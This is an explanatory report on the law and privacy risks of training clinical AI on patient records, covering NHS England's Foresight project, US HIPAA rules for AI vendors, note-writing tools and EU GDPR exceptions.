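The researchers had a good reason to want records from the whole population. According to pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, Chris Tomlinson, one of the project's leaders, argued that a model can help patients with every condition only if its training data includes those conditions. He was particularly concerned about minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about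 10 of a million records, but in about 570 of 57 million.

Foresight's developers hoped it would have a broad range of uses. NIHR UCLH BRC's May 2025 announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, mentions predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough to prevent some of them. The poster adds forecasting demand for services and simulating how patients would have done with a different treatment.

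### Why doctors objected

The joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) learned that Foresight's training data included GP records NHS England had collected for Covid research. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether the project had followed the correct processes, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. RCGP (2025) warned that losing patients' trust would undermine AI that could improve care and reduce GPs' workload.

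NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, but defended the project's safeguards. In Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), it said that only approved researchers had worked on the data, that they had done so inside the secure environment, and that NHS staff had to check any results before those results left it. NHS England also said that the Profession Advisory Group, a group of GP representatives, had reviewed the data-sharing agreement behind the project.

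The doctors' surprise is compatible with NHS England's statement about the review. The agreement dates from 2020 and covers a large programme on Covid and heart disease, led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, quotes official minutes in its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). The minutes show that the GP representatives discussed the application in June 2020 and July 2021. Work on Foresight started in 2023, so the GP representatives had reviewed the programme, but probably not a plan to train a general predictive model on the data.

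The Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), had its own board to approve individual projects. Members of the public helped review the projects, including Foresight. The board took about a month on average to decide, which was sensible in an emergency. But NHS England's public register of data uses did not list the approved projects separately, and medConfidential found no sign that NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data had examined Foresight.

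NHS England ended this arrangement in June 2025 and sent the centre's pending projects to the advisory group. According to the same complaint, the group did not support most of them at first. This suggests that the centre's board had been less strict, although Foresight was not among the projects the group reviewed.

### What the researchers had achieved

The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to the preprint, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, they had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full dataset. They had used it to predict direct and indirect outcomes of Covid and had made a first assessment of its accuracy, but had not yet asked NHS England to check those results for release.

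medConfidential concludes from this that the 2025 publicity had no evidence behind it. That is a fair criticism of NHS England's case study, which claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" when nobody outside the project could examine the results. It is less fair to the researchers, who could see their results inside the environment and followed the rules by not taking them out unchecked. Their announcement mostly described what the model could or might do, and in their preprint they call for "rigorous evaluation in real-world clinical settings" before any regulator approves the model.

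medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) also accuses the team of wanting to replace doctors' judgement. The passages it quotes from the preprint do not establish this. A model that predicts heart attacks could be ordinary decision support, with a doctor deciding what to do about the risk. The preprint does propose "real-time model deployment", and for that the researchers would need much stronger evidence than a first assessment on old records.

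According to medConfidential, the project was still paused after the preprint appeared, and the team had not applied to NHS England's advisory group to restart it. The campaigners suggest that the researchers avoided the group because it might have refused. The researchers may equally have seen little point in applying during an investigation, but that reason became weaker once the ICO reached its conclusions.

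Most of what is public about the ICO's investigation comes from medConfidential. It says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. The ICO also found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, so the complaint against HDR UK failed. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, part of which the ICO withheld. Publishing the ICO's reasons would help other researchers as well as critics, because researchers need to know how far an old permission extends.

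### Whether Foresight was Covid research

Under the purpose limitation principle, UK data protection law generally treats scientific research as compatible with the original reason for collecting data, provided there are safeguards. But NHS England collected the GP records in the Foresight case under emergency public health directions that restricted them to Covid purposes, so the research rule doesn't settle whether they could be used.

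The researchers say they respected the restriction. Their slides state that the data were available for Covid-related research only, and Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* reported the same limit when the pilot launched. This weakens medConfidential's suggestion that the Covid limit was an afterthought, although the announcement gave it little prominence. Covid also affects health in many indirect ways. To find out whether an infection leads to more heart attacks, for example, a model needs data on heart attacks and the patients' earlier illnesses.

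But the same training produces a model that can predict heart attacks in people who have never had Covid, and restricting the tests to Covid doesn't change what the model has learned. Purpose limitation works best when a researcher has a specific question and can list the data needed to answer it. The developer of a general model wants as much data as possible, and may decide later what to use the model for.

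The strongest defence of Foresight is that NHS England controlled its use as well as its training. According to the slides, the model and its predictions had to stay in the secure environment under the same agreement, so nobody could legally use it to plan cancer services, for example. This defence is weaker if the team always intended the Covid pilot to lead to general use. A narrower model, trained only on the conditions needed for particular Covid questions, would have been easier to justify but much less useful.

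medConfidential reports that a new government direction in 2026 authorised the reuse of the pandemic GP data for other purposes. This may remove the main legal obstacle to a model like Foresight, but it does not show that the earlier training complied with the old rules. Patients might also reasonably doubt a promise to use their data only in an emergency if the government can withdraw that promise afterwards and keep the data.

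### GPs' control over their patients' records

Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records. The partners decide what to share and are legally accountable for it. Hospitals make the same decision for their own records, but a GP record usually covers far more of a person's life.

GPs lose most of this control when they hand over a copy of the data. When NHS England collected GP data from across the country in 2020, it became responsible for its copy. The practices then had to rely on NHS England's promises, including that the Profession Advisory Group would review uses of the data. The doctors cared so much about this procedural step because it was almost the only influence they had left.

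It is harder to say who controlled the data within the project. medConfidential argues that HDR UK was a controller, partly because the preprint directs requests for data access to an HDR UK address. This is weak evidence, since an organisation can handle enquiries without making the decisions. The Data Science Centre's own procedures are better evidence, because under them its board decides whether to approve each project. According to medConfidential, the ICO nevertheless accepted that NHS England made the decisions.

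An earlier model, *BEHRT* (2019), shows one alternative. It used the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a research database to which about one in 10 British GP practices contributed, and included only practices that had agreed to have their records linked to hospital data. This left more control with GPs, but the database covered only about 7% of the population, so the training data would include far fewer people with rare diseases. Consent came from practices, not individual patients, so GP control does not ensure that patients have a say either.

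Ali reports that the government now proposes to shift control of patient records from clinicians to politicians. One national controller could approve useful research faster than thousands of practices and apply the same rules everywhere. But if patients distrusted its decisions, their own GP could no longer refuse to share their records.

### What opting out did

English patients have two main ways to object to uses of their records beyond their own care:

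| Opt-out | What it normally covers | Pandemic GP data |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, registered with the GP practice | GP records leaving the practice for research or planning | NHS England did not collect these patients' GP records |
| National data opt-out, registered with the NHS | Confidential information that identifies the patient, used for research or planning | NHS England did not apply it |

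A Type 1 opt-out did not cover hospital records. A patient who had registered one could therefore still be among the 57 million, with their hospital admissions and vaccinations included but not their GP history.

The national opt-out does not apply in a public health emergency, so NHS England had a legal reason not to apply it. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic research. If Foresight was not pandemic research, the exception might not have covered it. But the opt-out generally does not apply to data that the NHS regards as anonymised either, so NHS England might still have included patients who had opted out. The researchers did not know who had opted out, so they could not have excluded those patients themselves.

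This is hard to explain to patients, who may assume that opting out of research means researchers will not use their records. Some may also respond to one controversy by opting out of all data sharing. About 60,000 more people opted out of NHS data sharing over four months in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). Health minister James Frith blamed mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's main data platform. That is only about 0.1% of the population, but if opt-outs are concentrated in certain groups, models will gradually represent those groups less well.

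The campaigners Booth and Smith (2026) warn in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* that under the government's Health Bill an opt-out may one day "do less than it does today", and that ministers may make people register their objections again.

### Whether the records were still personal data

NHS England removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, and replaced them with a code that links all of a patient's events. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in 2025, called the result "anonymised". This was misleading, because ICO guidance treats such pseudonymised records as personal data, at least when they are held by an organisation that can trace them back to patients.

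The records may also identify someone without the code. The complaint to the ICO gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates she gave birth stay in the record, and her friends and relatives know them. Roughly 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day. If each had also given birth on one other random day in the previous ten years, on average only about 0.4 of them would share a particular second date (1,600 ÷ 3,650). A third date would almost certainly single her out. Anyone who found her record this way could read the rest of it, including diagnoses she had told nobody about.

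medConfidential now says that NHS England, HDR UK, the ICO and the researchers all agree that the data were personal. This means that the GDPR's rules on fairness, transparency and purpose applied to the project. It does not mean that the researchers needed each patient's consent, because UK law allows research in the public interest on other grounds. The American approach is more permissive, since HIPAA no longer protects records once a hospital has de-identified them by an approved method.

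The secure environment greatly reduced the risk that someone would look for the woman with three children. Researchers could work on the records but not download them, and their contracts forbade attempts to identify patients. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher who was not involved in the project, welcomed these controls, pharmaphorum reports. The controls protect the records well, but if a model leaves the environment, some of the information could leave with it.

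### How a trained model can reveal patients

A model can memorise parts of its training data, even though it stores parameters and not a list of patients. It then reproduces details specific to one record instead of applying a pattern learned from many. If Foresight predicts metformin for a person with diabetes, it has probably learned how doctors treat diabetes. But if it gave one woman a 60% chance of an HIV diagnosis, when a model trained without her record would give 0.2%, it would almost certainly have memorised her diagnosis.

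In an extraction attack, someone gets a model to reproduce details from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early language model, including names and phone numbers. Some passages had appeared in only one training document. Carlini and others later found that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when passages are repeated in the data, and when the attacker supplies more of the surrounding text. For a health-record model, that text would be events the attacker already knows about the patient.

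In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can work because models are often slightly more confident in their predictions about records they were trained on. A successful attack on a model trained at an HIV clinic would reveal that the person was probably a patient there, but an attack on Foresight would reveal very little because nearly everyone in England was in the data. Extraction is the more serious danger for a national model.

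Recent studies of health models suggest that the danger is real but depends on the attacker. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on medical text, including more than 13,000 hospital records from Yale. They found more memorisation than earlier studies had reported for general text. Much of it was harmless or useful, such as standard phrases and medical facts, but the models also reproduced some sensitive clinical content.

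Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied a model closer to Foresight, trained on coded health records. They developed tests to distinguish memorised details from good predictions, and found that the model leaked more when the attacker already knew more about the patient. A leak that requires a dozen dated laboratory results is a minor threat, since anyone with those results probably has the record already. Leaks are much more dangerous when the attacker needs only a person's age and a few well-known events, especially for people with rare conditions.

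One proposed way to avoid sharing real patient records is to share artificial ones generated by a model. But the generator can also memorise real patients, and *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues that these generators need the same kind of privacy audit as language models.

medConfidential complains that the Foresight team never assessed how it would prove that its model contained no personal data. The lack of a test mattered little while the model stayed in the secure environment, where its only users already had access to the records. It would matter a lot if hospitals began to use the model. Keeping the parameters inside the environment and sending out only predictions would help, but would not be enough, because an attacker can extract memorised details by asking the right questions. medConfidential would prefer researchers to test the model inside the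 environment and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This would protect privacy well but would rule out using Foresight to predict the risks of individual patients in ordinary care.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one patient. Let *D* be a set of records that includes a particular patient and *D′* the same set without that patient. *M* is the training method, which involves some randomness, and *S* is any set of models that it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*, in both directions,

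Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. If ε is 1 and δ (delta) is negligible, including the patient can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's record was in the HIV clinic's training data. However closely they studied the model, they could raise that estimate to only about 2.7%. If ε were 8, the limit would be a factor of nearly 3,000, so the formula would guarantee almost no protection.

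δ allows for a small probability that the protection fails. It needs to be far below one divided by the number of patients, because a method that published one randomly chosen patient's whole record would satisfy the formula with δ at exactly that value.

The guarantee limits only what an attacker can learn because of one patient's participation. A model can still learn that smoking causes lung cancer and correctly predict that a smoker is at risk, even if that smoker was never in the data.

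Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each patient's record can change the model's parameters during training and then adding random noise to the changes. Noise large enough to hide any single patient makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases. With ε at 1, a published count of patients typically has to be off by one or two. This makes no difference to a count of 100,000 people with diabetes, but it can make a count of three people with a rare disease useless. Training adds noise at a very large number of steps, so the total loss of accuracy can be much greater.

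*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss in models that read chest X-rays and predicted deaths in hospital. Stronger privacy made the models much less accurate, and large demographic groups influenced their predictions disproportionately. This is a serious problem for Foresight, because its developers justified using the whole population's records on the grounds that this would benefit minorities and people with rare diseases. These patients are most at risk from memorisation, and differential privacy would protect them partly by preventing the model from learning about them.

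More data eases the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. With 570 patients instead of 10, a model can learn about a disease without depending heavily on any one of them. A national dataset therefore suits differential privacy better than a single hospital's records, but it also puts more people at risk if the protection fails.

### Removing a patient after training

NHS England can delete a patient's record from a database, but that does not change a model already trained on it. The record's influence is spread across many parameters and mixed with that of millions of other people's records. The only fully reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch without that record.

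Retraining a national model for every objection would be extremely expensive. Developers could collect objections and leave those patients out of the next version, but the old version would keep whatever it had memorised for as long as anyone used it. Alternatively, they could split the patients into groups, say 100, and train a separate small model on each. When a patient objects, they would retrain only the model for that patient's group. But the models' combined predictions are usually less accurate than a single model's because each is trained on only 1% of the patients, and the loss of accuracy is again worst for rare diseases.

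Quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a record. They are less certain, because a model may stop reproducing a diagnosis in response to one question but still reveal it in response to another, and it is difficult to prove that no such question exists. Differential privacy is a partial alternative, because if ε is small, the model would have been nearly the same without the patient's record.

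Under UK law, patients can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, but there is an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. An organisation could also argue that erasure does not apply to a model because the model is not personal data. That argument is more convincing if the organisation has tested whether the model memorised patient data.

In July 2025 Foresight was in a locked folder in the secure environment, according to medConfidential. If no copy has left that environment, NHS England has the simpler option of deleting the model, which would remove everyone's data from it at once but also destroy the work.

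## When vendors may train on patient data from hospitals

In 2026 Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked access to OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot for clinicians. It had found that a doctor had given the chatbot details from the records of over 100 patients. Patrick Woodard, the chief information officer, then faced objections to the block, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), which credits the news site STAT with the story.

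In April 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that US health care providers could enter patient data under its standard contract, but it left users responsible for complying with privacy law. This raises the questions of who may accept such a contract for a hospital and what the company may then do with the data. In general, a vendor may train its own products on a US hospital's records if it de-identifies them first and the hospital's contract permits this. It can rarely use identifiable records this way without each patient's permission.

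### Contracts that doctors accept for themselves

The study that Harvard Medical School described covered 271 million OpenEvidence queries, about 285 per clinician. If one query in 1,000 contained identifiable patient details, clinicians would have disclosed such details 271,000 times. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for the company, and advises doctors never to enter data that could identify a patient.

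Many of these clinicians signed up without their employer. Mount Sinai's library guide, *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*, says that anyone who uses the tool is assumed to have agreed to its terms. But a doctor's agreement does not necessarily cover the hospital's records. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that contracts with individual users do not permit them to share the hospital system's data. MaineHealth had tried to negotiate its own contract with OpenEvidence, but they had not agreed on terms.

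Other companies also deal directly with clinicians. Doximity, which runs a network for doctors, includes a privacy contract with the individual provider in its terms of service. Aguilar (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had launched a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians and offered to sign agreements covering patient data.

A hospital that blocks these tools may push doctors to use them on their phones. In Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, a survey of 518 health workers, 17% said they had used AI without their employer's approval. Wolters Kluwer sells a rival to OpenEvidence, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, but people tend to under-report breaking rules at work.

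Hospitals can negotiate stronger data protections than a doctor gets by accepting a vendor's standard terms. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, says that OpenEvidence will use information from its patient records only to support those patients' care and will not store it. Mount Sinai in New York put a link to OpenEvidence in its record system but gave the company no patient data. A Mount Sinai official told The New York Times, in an article republished by the Miami Herald, that the hospital would not simply hand over a patient's data.

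In December 2026 OpenEvidence offered every US health system free integration with patient records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes contracts with whole institutions (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*), which could end the confusion over who has agreed to what. Integration could also send the company far more patient data than doctors now type in by hand, so the contract terms will matter more.

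### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA applies to "covered entities": health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who electronically handle transactions such as billing. A doctor who owns a practice can sign a contract on its behalf. An employed doctor is normally part of the hospital's workforce, so the hospital must approve the contract.

A vendor becomes a "business associate" when it handles identifiable health information on a covered entity's behalf. The two must sign a business associate agreement that sets out what the vendor may do with the data. The vendor must protect the data, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the data if feasible. Abridge makes note-writing software, and its *Business Associate Agreement* covers information the company creates as well as information it receives,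 so the draft note has the same protection as the conversation.

If an employee gives identifiable records to a vendor without a valid agreement, the hospital must normally treat this as a breach and notify the patients, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

A hospital's agreement with a vendor generally cannot let the vendor do anything with the data that the hospital could not lawfully do itself. Under two HIPAA exceptions, a vendor may use the data for its own "proper management and administration" and may combine several hospitals' data for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. A contract from pMD (2025), a health software company, still requires the company to obtain assurances of confidentiality before it discloses patient data to others for its own management, unless the law requires the disclosure.

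HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule also requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to disclose only what the purpose requires. The rule does not apply when a hospital sends records to another health care provider for treatment, so a doctor can send a specialist the whole file. An AI vendor is not usually a provider, so the wording of this exception does not cover it. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a dose of apixaban should therefore enter the patient's age, weight and kidney test result but not the name.

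The University of Pennsylvania's *Business Associate Agreement* (2024), for a health platform the university runs, includes the minimum necessary rule. The rule restricts a chatbot query much more than it restricts a note-writing tool, which has to process nearly everything the patient says.

### Two ways to de-identify a record

HIPAA stops protecting a record once someone has de-identified it by either of two methods:

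- Safe harbour: the hospital or vendor removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and voice prints. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.
- Expert determination: a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the reasons.

Suppose a note reads: "Mrs Alvarez, 91, fell on 14 March while conducting the choir at St Anne's in Millbrook." Under safe harbour, her name and the town must be removed, her age changed to "90 or over" and the date reduced to the year. The church's name should also be removed because it reveals the location. But a choir conductor aged 90 or over may still be easy to recognise, and software that searches only for names and dates would leave that description in the data.

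Expert determination is more flexible. An expert might let a developer keep the time between a fall and a later operation, which is useful for training, if other details are vague enough. The method's quality depends on the expert, whom the hospital or vendor usually pays. HIPAA does not require a regulator to approve the result before anyone uses the data.

### What a vendor may train on

HIPAA's rules do not mention training AI, so the answer depends on whose purpose the training serves:

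| Purpose of the model | Identifiable records | De-identified records |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for the hospital that supplied them | Generally allowed if the contract permits it and the work supports the hospital's care or operations | Allowed if the contract lets the vendor de-identify |
| The vendor's own products | Usually needs each patient's written authorisation | Allowed on the same condition, unless the contract forbids it |

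A hospital could, for example, hire a company to train a model that predicts falls on its own wards. HIPAA counts quality improvement as part of a hospital's operations, so the company would not need each patient's permission. If the company then sold the model to other hospitals, it would be using the records for its own business.

The argument that improving software is part of a vendor's "proper management and administration" is weak, though possible because HIPAA's rules do not define that phrase. If every improvement to a commercial product counted as administration, the limits on a vendor's use of patient data would restrict very little. The exception for combining data is more promising when all the hospitals involved benefit, though it fits a comparison of their infection rates better than a product for new customers. For research, an ethics or privacy board can also waive the need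 for authorisation if a study meets certain conditions.

Vendors have much more freedom with de-identified data, which may explain why two sources disagree about OpenEvidence. LMG Security, a security firm, claims in *Better Than Google, Still Risky* that the contract individual doctors accept lets OpenEvidence train on their data forever. AI for Medical, a website that reviews such products, reports that OpenEvidence's privacy materials rule out training on protected health information. Both could be right if OpenEvidence may de-identify the data first, since the data would then no longer be "protected health information". A hospital that wants to prevent this should forbid the vendor from de-identifying data for its own purposes, as well as from training on identifiable records.

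OpenEvidence's *Trust Center* states that the company keeps data from live use out of its development and testing systems unless it needs them to fix a customer's problem, and that it deletes data no longer needed when a customer asks. If a doctor signed up alone, the "customer" may be the doctor, and the hospital could then find it hard to have its patients' data deleted.

HIPAA does not require hospitals to ask patients before de-identifying their records, and it gives patients no right to opt out. Even when a hospital offers a choice about sharing data, patients may struggle to use it. In *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out*, Rosenblat (2026) describes needing a notary, getting wrong information from employees and finding that the hospital did not follow its own policies.

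Patients who object afterwards may not succeed in court either. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google patient records to develop predictive models. The records had no names but included dates of care and doctors' free-text notes. A patient sued in 2019, arguing that Google could work out who the patients were. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because he had not shown that anyone had identified him or was likely to. It did not decide whether the hospital had de-identified the records properly.

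### From the microphone to the note

Note-writing tools give vendors especially rich data. Suppose a patient sees her doctor about headaches. The doctor starts a phone app that records the visit and sends the audio to the vendor's servers. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The doctor corrects and signs the note, which becomes part of the patient's record. The vendor or hospital deletes the recording immediately or after a set period.

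Each stage produces data that a developer could train on. Recordings can improve speech recognition, particularly for accents and drug names. The doctor's corrections may be more valuable, because they show the vendor where its draft was wrong. A recording is hard to de-identify, since the patient's voice may identify her and she may mention her employer or her children's names. A transcript is easier to de-identify, but the example of Mrs Alvarez shows how many identifying details can remain.

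Abridge's *Privacy Policy* says that the company processes hospitals' data solely on their behalf. The contract with each hospital is therefore decisive, because the hospital can authorise the vendor to de-identify data or refuse. Other companies may also handle the data. Elation Health, which makes medical record software, says in its *AI Data Use Policy* that its outside AI suppliers may use the data they process only to answer the specific request. A hospital should check for a similar restriction on every company that receives the recording or transcript.

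### Lawsuits over consent

State law often protects patients from recording more strictly than HIPAA does. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, while most states require the agreement of only one participant, who could be the doctor.

In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego that uses Abridge, and asked the court to let him represent other patients. According to his complaint, a doctor recorded his appointment without his consent, but the note included a statement that he had agreed. He also alleged that the vendor kept recordings for about 30 days and that Sharp could not have his recording deleted immediately.

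Under California's wiretapping law, a vendor's ability to reuse a patient's recorded conversation can matter even if the patient cannot prove that the vendor reused it. A company that only operates a recording tool for one participant may be treated as part of that participant's side. A company that can use the conversation for itself looks more like an eavesdropper. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed a claim against Google to proceed over AI that listened to customer service calls. The judge considered it enough that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models. Other judges have asked whether the company actually used the conversations for itself.

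A vendor that gives up any right to reuse recordings is therefore safer under the stricter test. The hospital still needs the patient's consent to record, and a sign in the waiting room may not be enough.

### Deleting the only evidence

The Sharp case also shows why deleting recordings can hurt patients. The recording could prove whether the doctor asked for permission or the software invented the patient's consent. Once someone deletes it, only the note and people's memories remain as evidence.

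The same problem affects medical details. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose note-writing tool used OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition model, erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Some were violent, and others included invented medical treatments. The recordings were not of medical appointments, many of the speakers had a language disorder, and speech recognition has improved since. But a doctor who signs a note at the end of a long day could easily miss one invented sentence.

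Keeping the transcript instead of the audio lets a reviewer find mistakes in the note but not in the transcription. If a patient says she takes 15 mg of a drug and the transcript reads 50 mg, the note will match the transcript, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

Keeping every recording also has risks. Patients may tell a doctor about abuse, drug use or an affair that never appears in the note, and a thief could publish the conversation in the patient's own voice. Hospitals also have a self-interested reason to delete recordings, because a patient's lawyer could use one in a malpractice case. That should not count in favour of deletion, since the recording might equally clear the doctor.

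Suppose a hospital system records 100,000 visits in a 30-day month and doctors sign their notes the same day. The number of recordings it holds depends on the retention period:

| Policy | Recordings held at a time | Can staff check an error that a patient reports after two weeks? | After three months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete once the doctor signs | About 3,300 | No | No |
| Keep all for 7 days | About 23,000 | No | No |
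| Keep all for 30 days | 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Keep all for a year | About 1.2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a random 1% for 180 days, delete the rest at signing | About 9,300 | For 1 patient in 100 | For 1 patient in 100 |

Reviewing the sample of 1,000 recordings a month is a good way to measure the tool's accuracy. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, reviewers should find about 20, and their estimate of the error rate would typically fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. They could also detect a large rise in errors after the vendor updates its model. The software must choose the sample at random, because doctors might leave out their worst visits if they could choose which recordings to keep.

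But sampling rarely helps an individual patient. Of the 2,000 patients with a serious error in their notes each month, 1,980 would have no recording to prove it. A hospital could combine the two approaches by keeping all recordings for 30 days and a 1% sample for longer. Most patients could then read the note and challenge it while the audio still existed. The hospital could also let a patient have the recording deleted early, after warning them that nobody could check the note against it afterwards.

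The hospital should keep the sampled recordings on its own systems and use them only to check the notes. If the vendor holds the recordings and can train on them, patients have reason to suspect that "quality control" is a pretext for product development.

### De-identified scans in Australia

Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED, Australia's largest radiology chain, supplied scans and reports from fewer than 30 million imaging sessions to Annalise.ai, a company it had set up with the AI developer Harrison.ai. After the news site Crikey reported in 2024 that patients had not been asked, the Australian privacy regulator made inquiries and examined how the data had been de-identified.

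I-MED used software to find and remove text that could identify patients, including text on the images. It also replaced patient numbers with scrambled codes and shifted dates at random. Its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone. Some personal information remained in the data in a small number of cases.

In 2025 Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, concluded that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they were no longer personal information. Privacy law therefore did not require patients' consent for the developer to use them. She closed her inquiries without opening a full investigation, but said this was not an endorsement of I-MED's conduct and kept the option of looking into it again.

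The result is close to what HIPAA would probably allow, but Australian patients also got a public account of how the company had removed their identities, which American patients rarely get. That account addresses the main concern of patients who worry that a stranger might recognise them, but not the objection of those who don't want a company to profit from their scans, however anonymous.

Scans are also easier to share safely than recordings of visits. A chest X-ray contains no conversation. The radiology provider keeps the original in the patient's record, so removing identifiers from the developer's copy does not destroy evidence a doctor may need later.

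### Orders to delete a model

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use can still benefit from that data after deleting it, because it still has the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore required some companies to delete their models too.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 the commission settled a case involving health information against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. WW had to delete the data, destroy any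 algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million.

Such orders are a stronger deterrent than a modest fine, which a company could treat as the price of a valuable model. They also avoid the difficulty of removing individual patients' details from a trained model, which may have memorised some of them. But if thousands of hospital doctors relied on a note-writing tool, its sudden withdrawal could delay care for patients who had nothing to do with the violation. A regulator could reduce the harm by giving the vendor a deadline to train a replacement on lawful data.

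An order also works only if the company can tell which data went into which model. Hospitals could require vendors to keep records of this and could reserve the right to audit them. The FTC can act against most commercial vendors, but generally not against non-profit organisations, which run many US hospitals. The health department's Office for Civil Rights can penalise both hospitals and vendors for violating HIPAA.

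### Promises to people who upload their own records

HIPAA usually does not apply when patients give their records to a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's company is not working for their hospital. The main protection is then the company's own promise, which the FTC can enforce.

Vendors' promises about training on health data differ. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said it did not train its foundation models on conversations there. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* instead leaves users to choose whether their conversations and memories are used to train the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced connections to personal health records the same month and said it would not train on users' health data. An unconditional promise protects people better than a setting, because many will never look for the setting.

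OpenAI treats hospitals differently from consumers. Its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers to enter protected health information unless they have a business associate agreement with the company. The same blood test result can therefore be covered by HIPAA when a hospital enters it, but only by OpenAI's consumer terms when the patient does.

OpenAI's policy allows users to delete their health conversations at any time, but a court can order the company to keep them. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts but not business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

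## European rules for training and checking models on health data

The European Union protects de-identified patient records more strictly than the United States does, because the GDPR normally covers coded records for anyone who can trace them to the patients. A company needs a legal ground to train a model on such records, and a hospital needs one to check whether the model works. From March 2029, a law called the European Health Data Space will give both a standard way to apply for records.

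### The ban on using health data, and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data, along with data on genetics, ethnic origin and other sensitive subjects, unless an exception applies. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing them. Four exceptions matter most for clinical AI:

- Care: a hospital may use patients' data to diagnose and treat them, and to manage its services.
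- Public health: EU or national law may allow uses that keep health care and medical devices safe.
- Research: EU or national law may allow scientific research with safeguards, such as replacing names with codes.
- Explicit consent: the patient agrees to a specific use.

Running a model on a patient's scan usually counts as care, and a hospital can often check its own model for the same reason. A company that trains a product normally needs the research exception or consent. It also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a public task or a "legitimate interest". The research exception depends largely on national law, so a company that wants scans from several countries may face different rules in each.

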